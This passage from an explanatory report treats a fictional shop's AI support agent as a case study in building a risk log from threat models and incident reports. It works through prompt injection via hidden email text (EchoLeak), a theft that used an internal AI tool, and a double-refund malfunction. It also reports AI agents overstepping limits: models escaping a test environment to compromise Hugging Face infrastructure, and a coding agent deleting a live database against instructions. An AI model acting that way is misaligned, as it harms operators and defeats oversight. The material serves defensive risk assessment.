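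Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first says that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but later describes a smaller role for it, in reaching the two developers' systems. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that the only novelty was the attackers' use of the victim's AI and that none of the other steps "required a model."

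Segal's version fits Binance's account best, but it doesn't establish what the tool did. The attackers may have tricked its model, or they may have used permissions it already had, as they might have with any program for managing other people's computers. It is also unclear whether they could have reached the two engineers without the tool. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is weak evidence that the permissions were too broad, since a company might do the same as a precaution.

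The team can therefore record in the log that real attackers used a victim's internal AI tool to help them spread from one computer to others, but it shouldn't cite the theft as prompt injection. The theft still reveals a gap in the shop's threat model, which listed customers, strangers and a former employee, but not an outsider in control of a current employee's computer. Such a person might be able to rewrite the agent's instructions, so the team opens a new entry, R-09.

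The invented shop's two evidence items look like this. The team has added a row for the stage the attack has reached.

| Field | E-04: EchoLeak | E-11: Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the observation | January 2025; public on 11 June 2025 | 20 to 29 October 2026; public on 3 November |
| Source and kind of evidence | Researchers' disclosure; Microsoft confirmed the flaw | The victim's own account, read through the press |
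| The observation itself | An outsider's email could make an assistant leak confidential data | Attackers used an internal AI tool to help take over two engineers' computers |
| Configuration | Copilot before the fix of May 2025; not C-1 | Binance's tool in October 2026; not C-1 |
| Method and conditions | Researchers attacked a commercial product; the user only had to ask a question | Criminals already controlled one employee's computer |
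| Count and exposure | One working attack; success rate unknown | One theft; other attempts with the tool unknown |
| Stage | Demonstrated; no known use | Used |
| Known limits | Different product, different filter, no payments | Nobody outside knows what the tool's model did |
| Entries it bears on | R-07, and the entry on sending out a customer's address | R-09 |

### Attacks that nobody sees or publishes

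Monitoring counts the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose the shop's filter stops 12 genuine attempts in June. If the filter catches a share *r* of all attempts, the number it missed is

missed = caught × (1 − r) / r

The 12 attacks in the shop's log are the ones its filter caught. The shop missed about one more if the filter catches 90% of attacks, or 28 more if it catches 30%, and the log would look the same either way. A better filter would also raise the number of attacks logged, and the team could easily mistake the increase for a wave of attacks.

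Checking a sample of refunds is a better use of time than reading a random sample of the emails that got through, because every attack that achieves its goal under R-07 ends in a refund. If 28 of 200,000 emails are attacks, a random sample of 2,000 has only about a one in four chance of containing any.

Binance shows how reassuring such counts can look. It had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. In May, OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) summarised the company's claim to have prevented 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in just over a year. These were mostly different from the October theft, but neither figure is accompanied by the number of attacks that succeeded.

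Companies also choose what to publish. McGregor argues that they work together fairly readily on security, but that fear of liability makes accidents and malfunctions much harder to share. If that is right, outside evidence will add many attacks to the shop's log but almost no failures like the postal strike, however common those are. Individuals have reasons to keep quiet too. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job hunting to report it, and suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish this. A support worker who had switched off the email filter to clear a backlog would be in much the same position.

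Microsoft gave EchoLeak a higher severity score than the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) did, so vendors don't always play down their own flaws.

### Severity scores and failures that happen only sometimes

The two scores for EchoLeak were 9.3 and 7.5, and the gap comes down to judgement. Both assessors gave the attack 3.9 for ease, which is the maximum. NVD added 3.6 for impact, making 7.5. Microsoft judged that the harm spread beyond the component with the flaw and that an attacker might also alter some data. This raised the impact to 4.7 and brought in a multiplier:

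1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

CISA, which uses categories instead of a number, also changed its rating. It first rated the technical impact "partial", as Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows, and changed this to "total" three days later. A log that copies a severity score should record who assigned it.

A harder problem is that CVSS is designed for attacks that either work or don't, while the same hidden instruction to a language model might succeed in two of a hundred emails. The closest CVSS field is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Changing it from low to high would lower NVD's score for EchoLeak from 7.5 to 5.9, with no score in between for an attack that works 2%, 30% or 90% of the time.

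A low success rate may not protect the shop much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2%, an attacker who sends 150 emails has about a 95% chance of getting at least one refund. A 2% success rate would be far less worrying if the shop blocked a sender after the first suspicious email and opening new accounts was slow. A score attached to a product can't account for these limits on repeated attempts, because they depend on how each customer has set the product up.

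Exploitation forecasts can also be misleading for hosted AI. In November 2026, the GCVE record still listed a 7% chance that EchoLeak would be exploited within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of other flaws. Microsoft had fixed its servers 18 months earlier, leaving no old version to attack. The forecast probably reflects how much people have written about EchoLeak.

Attempts to adapt the scores to AI are at an early stage. Microsoft publishes its own severity label next to the CVSS score, and the two can differ widely. For example, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw with a medium score of 5.3 and a Microsoft label of "Critical". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. An early draft from 2025 averages the CVSS score with a second score out of ten, which gives up to one point for each of ten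 features such as autonomy, use of tools and unpredictable output. The second score is therefore higher for an agent with a payment tool than for a chatbot, which is less dangerous. But unpredictability can add no more than half a point to the average, and the draft still has no field for a success rate.

People in the field do not yet agree on terms. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes of a NIST meeting held in January 2026. For now, the shop would do better to record the published score, the stage of the attack and the success rate in separate fields. The success rate will stay at "unknown" until somebody attacks the shop's own agent and counts how often the attacks succeed.

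## Incident reports from systems in use

Once its agent answers real customers, the shop can learn how the agent behaves from complaints, software alarms and staff who notice something odd, but not from reports about other companies' systems. A single confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen, which a threat model can't do. It is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens, because nobody knows at first how many similar failures went unnoticed.

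### From a complaint to a log entry

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes on 17 November 2026 that she has received two refunds of 60 euros for one broken lamp and wants to pay one back. Every email goes to the agent, so her complaint about the agent may never reach a person. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends setting up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but this advice suits the shop too. A web form that goes straight to a member of staff would be enough.

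The next step is triage, which means deciding quickly whether the report is true, whether the failure is still happening, who else it could harm and whether a legal deadline applies. The payment records confirm both refunds. The head of support systems can't yet tell whether this was an attack, since a successful trick under R-07 could also produce two refunds for one lamp. He records the cause as unknown and requires staff approval for every refund until the team knows more. The shop had rejected this as too slow for everyday use, but can tolerate it for a week.

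Before anyone repairs anything, the team saves the original email with any hidden text, everything else the model read, the actions it requested, the replies from the database and the payment system, and the exact configuration. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), NIST's general guide to incident response, recommends that organisations preserve the integrity and provenance of such records. In practice, the team makes a read-only copy and notes who took it and when. Some of the evidence won't last. The shop may delete its database logs after 30 days, and the model's supplier may withdraw the version the agent was using.

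The saved email contains no hidden text, so R-07 is unlikely. According to the logs, the agent refunded the lamp on 9 November. Three days later the customer wrote to ask when the money would arrive. The database was slow and returned an empty result, and the agent paid again.

That explanation is plausible, but the team still has to test it. Engineers replay the second email in a copy of the system that can't make payments. The agent requests another refund in 17 of 20 runs when the database returns an empty result, and in none of 20 runs when it returns the correct record. They repeat the test because a language model can respond differently to the same input. An engineer who replayed the email only once with an empty result would have had about a 15% chance of seeing nothing wrong and dropping the right explanation. Asking the model why it paid can't replace these tests, because it can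 give a convincing reason that is false. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) gives general reasons why causes are hard to establish. Failures depend on a particular system's context, data and components, they can originate at many points in its life, and their cause may not be clear from its visible behavior.

The double refund had at least three causes. The database returned an empty result instead of an error, the agent took that to mean "not refunded", and the payment system allowed two full refunds on one order. Fixing any one of them would have prevented the loss. The payment system is the best place to start because a check there works no matter what the model does.

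The team looks for other cases. Since 1 June the agent has handled about 1.1 million emails, and the database has returned an empty result for 52 orders that the shop had already refunded. The agent requested a second refund for 44 of them. The payment system rejected three of those requests because the customers' cards had expired, and paid the other 41. So there were 41 incidents and three near misses, but only one complaint, since people rarely complain about receiving money.

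The evidence item looks like this:

| Field | E-12: double refunds |
|---|---|
| Date of the observation | Refunds between 1 June and 12 November 2026; complaint on 17 November |
| Source and kind of evidence | A customer's complaint, confirmed in the payment records |
| The observation itself | The agent refunded 41 orders twice |
| Configuration | C-1 |
| Method and conditions | Search of payment records; replay of one email, 20 times with an empty result and 20 times with the correct record |
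| Count and exposure | 41 paid and 3 rejected, out of 52 empty results on refunded orders; 1.1 million emails |
| Known limits | The search finds only second refunds on the same order; the replay used one customer's wording |
| Entries it bears on | R-10 |

R-10 is a new entry: "The order database returns an empty result and the agent pays a refund again." The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The shop should therefore turn automatic refunds back on only after it has tried to refund a test order twice and confirmed that the payment system rejects the second refund.

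### Attack, misuse and malfunction

People who handle incidents need some way to sort them, because an attack calls for a security team while a faulty database query calls for an engineer. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two working categories at a NIST workshop in May:

- **AI under attack** covers events that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of the information on them. Examples include prompt injection, theft of a model and tampering with training data.
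- **Misuse or malfunction** covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Examples include a model that helps a criminal build a weapon and a model that encourages a user's delusions.

The white-text email is an attack on the AI, and the double refunds are a malfunction. Some events fit both categories, such as a customer who notices the slow database and deliberately asks for a second refund. McGregor argues that misuse is also a security incident if the company hosting the model has forbidden the request. The shop could use separate labels for attack, misuse and malfunction, since misuse, unlike malfunction, has a culprit. An incident could have more than one label.

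The definitions also treat near misses differently. An attack counts even if it only "imminently" jeopardises a system, but a malfunction counts only if it caused harm. An organisation that used both definitions as written would therefore record near misses only for attacks, and might conclude that attackers were its main problem.

NIST, NSA and CISA use another definition in their October guidance. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator has set. Prompt injection doesn't count, because the attacker gave the instructions. The actions don't have to harm outsiders. The shop logged its three rejected refunds as near misses, but they could be incidents under this definition if 60 euros counts as significant. Anyone who compares a log's totals with those from another log has to state which definition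 they use.

NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report draws on more than 400 participants and identifies several areas for further work, including updating the general incident-response guidelines, helping model developers prepare, improving monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. These are participants' views, so they don't show how often poor evidence or unclear responsibilities have delayed a response. NIST now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in titles where it wrote "AI" in May, so a search for only one of the terms will miss relevant guidance.

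Responsibility is the most practical of these problems for the shop. The shop could explain the double refunds from its own logs, but if the developer had caused them by changing the model, the shop would have needed the developer's records. The two should agree on access to those records when they sign the contract.

### When the law requires a report

Several laws require companies to report AI incidents to an authority, but their thresholds are much higher than those of a risk log.

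| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start |
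| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Start at the beginning of 2027 |

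The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes before informing the authorities. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, indirect harm counts. For example, a provider would have to report a wrong analysis of a medical scan if a doctor relied on it and the patient was seriously harmed.

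The US deadlines in the table come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which notes that no federal law clearly requires such reports. California's law mostly limits critical safety incidents to those that involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

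An incident in July 2026 shows how far the thresholds differ. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. California's law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

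It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report it in the EU. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since nobody died and it caused no serious harm to property or infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The uncertainty has already affected reporting. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

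A company can also face an investigation over an incident that falls below a reporting threshold. California's attorney general opened one in September over the Hugging Face incident and later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). OpenAI itself had asked California in August to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, likewise concludes that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

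None of these laws would make the shop report its double refunds. Data protection law is more likely to apply. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, the shop may have 72 hours under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. For each incident, the team should record whether it reported the incident, to whom, and why or why not. If there is no official report, that means only that somebody judged the incident to be below a threshold.

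### Public collections of incidents

The shop can also look for failures in public collections. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors review each report, and people and software classify it. McGregor told the NIST workshop that the database held 6,173 reports in May 2026. A report is a single account, usually a news article, and many reports can describe the same incident.

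*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database in October 2025, or about 4.4 reports per incident. At that ratio, the reports in May would describe about 1,400 incidents. But the ratio varies by subject. The paper analysed 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, which had 565 reports, and 296 with deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), which had 1,114. Counting reports would make vehicle incidents look about half as common as deepfake incidents, when the database held only about a quarter as many.

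AIAAIC is an independent collection of publicly documented incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The controversies can include disputes over systems that haven't harmed anyone. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) drew 2,034 incidents from the collection.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies more on automation. The monitor's software finds news articles, groups those about the same event and classifies them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that news-based databases now hold thousands of incidents. Totals from different collections shouldn't be added together, because the same event can appear in more than one.

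All three collections depend on somebody publishing the story, so they are likely to miss minor failures, such as a shop refunding 41 people twice. Publication can also be slow. The vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database. Turri suggests borrowing from aviation, where staff can report failures confidentially and investigators share what they learn. A similar channel for AI might bring in reports of ordinary malfunctions that companies have little reason to publicise.

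A public collection can also make a claim seem better supported than it is. Abraham and colleagues report that a blog post on the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Why counts need exposure

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

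Suppose a system has 10 reported incidents in a year with 1 million sessions and 20 the next year with 4 million. The count has doubled, but the reported rate has halved from 10 to 5 per million sessions. The true rate has also halved only if people reported the same share of incidents in both years. If the company removed its complaint button in between, the reported rate could have fallen without the system becoming safer.

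Even with steady reporting, chance could explain some of the fall in the rate. The first year had a fifth of the sessions, so if the true rate never changed, about six of the 30 incidents should occur that year. Ten or more would still occur that year about 6% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Twice as many people are now harmed despite the lower rate. A regulator or a compensation fund may therefore care more about the count, while an engineer deciding whether a repair worked needs the rate.

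An incident rate also depends on what the incidents are counted against. The shop's agent made 41 double refunds in 1.1 million emails, or about 37 per million. All 41 were among the 52 cases where the database returned an empty result for a refunded order, a rate of 79%. If the database fails this way more often next month, the rate per email will rise even though the agent is no worse. The log should keep the rate per email to estimate losses and the rate per empty result to describe the fault.

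Waymo's driverless cars had the same problem without an attacker. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company had analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. These facts come from Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

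The two findings don't conflict. With 82% fewer injury crashes, Waymo's cars had about 18 for every 100 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The incident at the construction closure isn't in that count because nobody was hurt and it happened after the period analyzed. An average over millions of miles can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. To judge the risk at closures, Waymo would need to know how many closures its cars reached and how often they responded correctly.

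The log should record the closure as a near miss, with distribution shift as a likely cause that still needs testing. The entry should also note that several cars made the same mistake at the same place. Cars that share software don't fail independently, so this is closer to one failure seen several times than to several separate failures. The injury-crash rate belongs under a different entry and shouldn't be used to lower the rating of this one.

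### A test of news reports against official records

California also provided data for checking how well news reports track incidents. The state requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

One method for classifying AI incidents comes from public health, where officials often have to act on incomplete counts of a disease. It sorts each type of incident into one of six phases: no evidence that it occurs, rare, expanding rapidly without effective safeguards, persistent without effective safeguards, persistent but contained, and rare because safeguards work. Where the data allow, software adjusts the monthly counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention before it assigns a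 phase.

The news-based record was a poor guide to the official count. It never had more than four incidents in a month, while the official count reached 22. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay raised it only to 0.20. The software assigned both records to the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

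The general result is believable, but the exact figures need some caution. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but there are 74. The two records also differ in scope. The official one includes minor bumps that no journalist would cover, and the database includes some incidents outside California. The researchers found that incidents per mile fell, and they conclude that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the count. That may be true, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

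They then read the individual reports instead of relying on software. From these they could tell when companies entered and left the market, such as when Waymo's competitor Cruise left in October 2023. They conclude that incomplete data can be useful to people who know an industry. The test was weak because the researchers did the reading themselves and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous. On that assumption, a rise in incidents must come from more driving. The researchers acknowledge that the method found changes in where and how much the cars drove, not in how risky the cars were.

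There is no official record of exposure for deepfakes, so the researchers estimated it from the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight software projects. Adjusted for exposure, risk rose in March 2022, a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The pattern held when the researchers changed the model's settings. But stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, and a fraudster can use a tool without starring it. The shop has much better data because it can count its emails, refunds and empty results exactly.

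### Choosing past incidents that fit a new product

Past incidents are also useful to a team with no incidents of its own, if it can find the relevant ones. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens to rank AIAAIC's incidents by their relevance to a new product. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, reads a description of the product and of each incident, and assigns both a value for eight features, including the technology, the industry and the scale of use. The tool then calculates a score:

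score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × text similarity + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a feature, and 0 otherwise. The weights β and the constant *b* come from training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a match in technology adds 1.178 to the total, and a match in how people interact with the system adds 0.489.

The tool learned these weights from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. Tang and colleagues then compared RiskLens with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by how closely their descriptions resemble the product's. They used 50 products that weren't in the training data, and GPT-4o judged which method's suggestion was more relevant without being told which method had made it. It chose RiskLens's suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 comparisons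 on products from the following 20 months.

GPT-4o therefore judged a comparison between RiskLens, which had trained on GPT-4o's ratings, and a simpler method, which had not. The results mainly show that RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's ratings of relevance. One researcher also assessed 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the assessments, which matched GPT-4o's choices in 86% of cases. This agreement is some reassurance, though the sample was small and both researchers belonged to the project.

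Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. Participants rated their later plans higher on all 11 measures, and some said that real cases had replaced guesswork. There was no control group and nobody else graded the plans, so the improvement may partly come from doing the same task twice. Participants' suggestions led to 13 more features, such as existing safeguards and the mechanism of failure. GPT-4o chose the expanded version over the simpler method in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2% for the earlier version, but the criteria had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the tool got better.

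RiskLens can still find cases that a keyword search would miss. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The industries differ, but both products hold information about each user that other users must not see.

The tests didn't measure whether the suggested incidents later happened to the products, so a high score shouldn't be read as a probability. The shop could use such a ranking as a reading list and check whether its own agent has the part that failed in each incident. The expanded version gives a match in deployment setting more than twice the weight of a match in failure mechanism (0.839 against 0.356), but the mechanism matters more for this purpose. If a clinic's booking agent made duplicate appointments because a database returned nothing, the shop should read that report before one about another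 retailer's rude chatbot.

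## How threat models and incident reports differ as inputs

The invented shop's log now has entries from both threat models and incident reports. R-08, the instruction hidden in a delivery note, came from a diagram, and nobody has seen it happen. The team hadn't thought of R-10, the double refund, until a customer complained. Because the evidence is different, the team can write different things in each entry.

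| | Threat model | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of reasoning | From a cause to the harm it could lead to | From a harm back to its cause |
| Timing | Before anything fails, even before launch | After a failure, sometimes months after |
| Completeness | Only what the team thinks of, in the parts it drew | Only what happened, and what somebody noticed and reported |
| Frequency | Unknown | A count, or a rate if the team knows the exposure |
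| Who has reason to leave things out | People who would have to delay the launch or pay for repairs | People who could face blame or a lawsuit |
| What the team may write | "This could happen, by this path" | "This happened, in this configuration" |

### What each source can support

A threat model is enough to open an entry, but it doesn't show how often a failure happens, and expert guesses about frequency are unreliable. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two hospital teams that had listed and scored ways that treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. The teams expected most of these failures at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams' scores also bore little relation to how often each failure appeared in the hospitals' incident database. The teams may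 still have been closer to the truth, since staff don't report every incident. The frequency of R-08 is therefore best entered as "unknown".

A confirmed incident is proof only for the configuration in which it happened. The 41 double refunds are evidence about C-1. Once the payment system rejects second refunds, those 41 cases no longer show that the shop will lose money this way, but they still show that the model misreads an empty result.

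The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose the shop has never received a complaint that the agent sent out another customer's address. If each leak leads to a complaint with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance of no complaints after *k* leaks is (1 − d)ᵏ. Only one of the 41 double refunds led to a complaint. At that rate, the shop would still have about a 5% chance of receiving no complaints after 120 leaks. People may complain more readily about a leaked address than about an extra refund, but even if one in five leaks led to a complaint, the chance of no complaints after 13 leaks would be about the same. The team can't do this calculation for R-08, because it doesn't know whether any customer has tried the trick.

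### Who leaves things out

Companies rarely publicise their own incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The fear of liability that McGregor describes is one likely reason.

Some failures never reach a vendor's records because its reporting policy excludes them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among the policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it and four ruled them out. For jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules), three accepted reports and eight did not. The vendors' reasons aren't all self-serving. Google said that a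 jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Still, a company that finds no jailbreaks among its supplier's published vulnerabilities should check whether the supplier accepts reports of them.

Lists of possible risks also have gaps. The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. US law requires companies to disclose what would matter to an investor, so this difference is roughly what one would expect, and it doesn't show that the companies had failed to foresee the other harms. If only the people responsible for the shop's money write its threat model, the model could similarly list refunds in detail and barely mention leaked addresses.

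Sometimes the reason is a lack of effort. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 64,116 model cards (public descriptions of AI models) that had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections had no substantial content, and most of those still contained the blank template.

### How well recorded incidents fit threat catalogues

Two studies fitted nearly all the cases they reviewed into catalogues of threats, so a team might reasonably conclude that such a catalogue is close to complete. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) matched 451 of 487 public records of AI agent failures and weaknesses (93%) to OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. The other 36 were mostly errors of perception and planning in systems without generative AI, which the list doesn't cover. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory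 Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) fitted all 133 incidents it reviewed into its own nine categories.

These figures are weak evidence of whether anyone would have foreseen the events. Huwyler's "misuse" category, which covers 61% of the incidents, includes both prompt injection and deepfakes. A team that had written down "misuse" would get credit for predicting either, even if it had never thought about emails or refunds. Kumar and colleagues assigned many of their labels by rule after the events, and 285 of their records are research demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities, only five of which harmed anyone. They also acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents.

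The filings study shows how much the result depends on how broad the risk categories are. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types, half of the incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. For the same incidents and filings, the share fell to 42% with seven types and to 26% when any mention of any harm from AI counted as a match.

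A catalogue compiled from past attacks will fit those attacks well. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that MITRE ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. If the shop checked ATLAS against the incidents it was built from, even a perfect score would not show whether ATLAS covers new attacks.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps. It has 92 records that involved no attacker, and 87 of these involved real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A team that considers only attackers would miss such failures.

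A team also cannot use the mix of incidents in a database to decide which threats deserve attention. Rao and colleagues found that attacks on AI systems and security weaknesses in them made up 6% of the risks that researchers had listed, but 1% of the harms in the AI Incident Database. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents drawn from news reports, the share was 9%. The two collections draw on different sources and cover different periods, and either could be far from the true share, so the 1% figure does not show that researchers worry too much about attacks.

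### Checking a threat model against past incidents

A better check is to compare one system's threat model with that system's later incidents and see which of them it covered. Hospitals have done this with failure mode and effects analysis. In the antibiotics study, the teams had foreseen the kind of failure behind 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the nine they missed involved doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported failure.

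Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found something similar in radiotherapy for lung cancer. Their team listed 36 ways for treatment to go wrong, and these accounted for 25 of 38 incidents over two years. Most of the other 13 were delays, scheduling problems or scans that nobody took. The team had talked mainly about mistaken actions and had hardly considered omissions. The incidents it missed were fairly mild. The incident record had gaps too, as physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports and doctors filed none.

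These are small studies of hospitals, so the shop can't assume that it has foreseen 60% of its own failures. But the team can use the pattern of misses to look for gaps in its own log. R-07 to R-10 all cover things the agent does wrong, or could be made to do wrong, so the team should also ask what happens if the agent never answers a customer who is owed a refund, and whether anybody would notice.

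To run the check, the shop needs the threat model as it stood before the incident, because almost any failure seems predictable afterwards. It should also leave out incidents the team had read about while building the threat model. EchoLeak is a poor test because it was public a year before the shop opened its log. The double refunds and the Binance theft are fairer tests, and the shop's threat model predicted neither.

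Someone also has to decide what counts as a prediction. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two researchers separately compared two lists of risks for the same clinic. Their agreement on which risks matched was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they had to add a category for partial matches. The shop can require a match on both cause and event, and ask two people to judge. It should also decide beforehand whether near misses count, since definitions of an AI incident differ on this (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

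The reason for a miss matters more than the score. The shop missed the double refunds because it had considered who might attack the database but not what the agent would do if the database returned nothing. One incident can lead to several new entries because the same question applies to other components, such as whether an email goes through unscanned if the filter times out, or whether the agent sends a second refund if the payment system is slow to confirm the first.

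*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a pilot in which a radiotherapy department tried making this check routine. A safety officer reviewed reports of supposedly new problems. If the risk assessment already included the problem, the officer linked the report to the existing entry. This prevents duplicate entries and leaves a list of the failures that nobody had predicted.

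The threat model can in turn expose gaps in the incident record. For each path, the team asks what trace a successful attack would leave. The coffee machine attack in R-08 would look like an ordinary refund. The filter doesn't scan delivery notes, and the search that found the double refunds matched only orders with two refunds. The shop would have no record of this attack even if it had happened every week. It can look for past attacks by searching old delivery notes for text that reads like an instruction.

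### Estimating what both sources missed

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Suppose a threat model identifies 40 kinds of failure, incident reports reveal 25, and 15 appear in both. The team then knows of 40 + 25 − 15 = 50 kinds. The threat model found 15 of the 25 that came up in incidents, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the kinds that exist, then 40 is 60% of the total:

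total ≈ 40 × 25 / 15 ≈ 67

About 17 kinds would be missing from both lists. This estimate comes from capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Even if all the method's assumptions held, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 50 to 80 for the total number of kinds.

The main assumption is that a failure found by one source is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is rarely true, because some failures are obvious to everybody. Suppose there are really 100 kinds, 20 obvious and 80 obscure:

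| | Obvious (20) | Obscure (80) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model finds | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Incidents reveal | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Expected in both | 12 | 3 | 15 |

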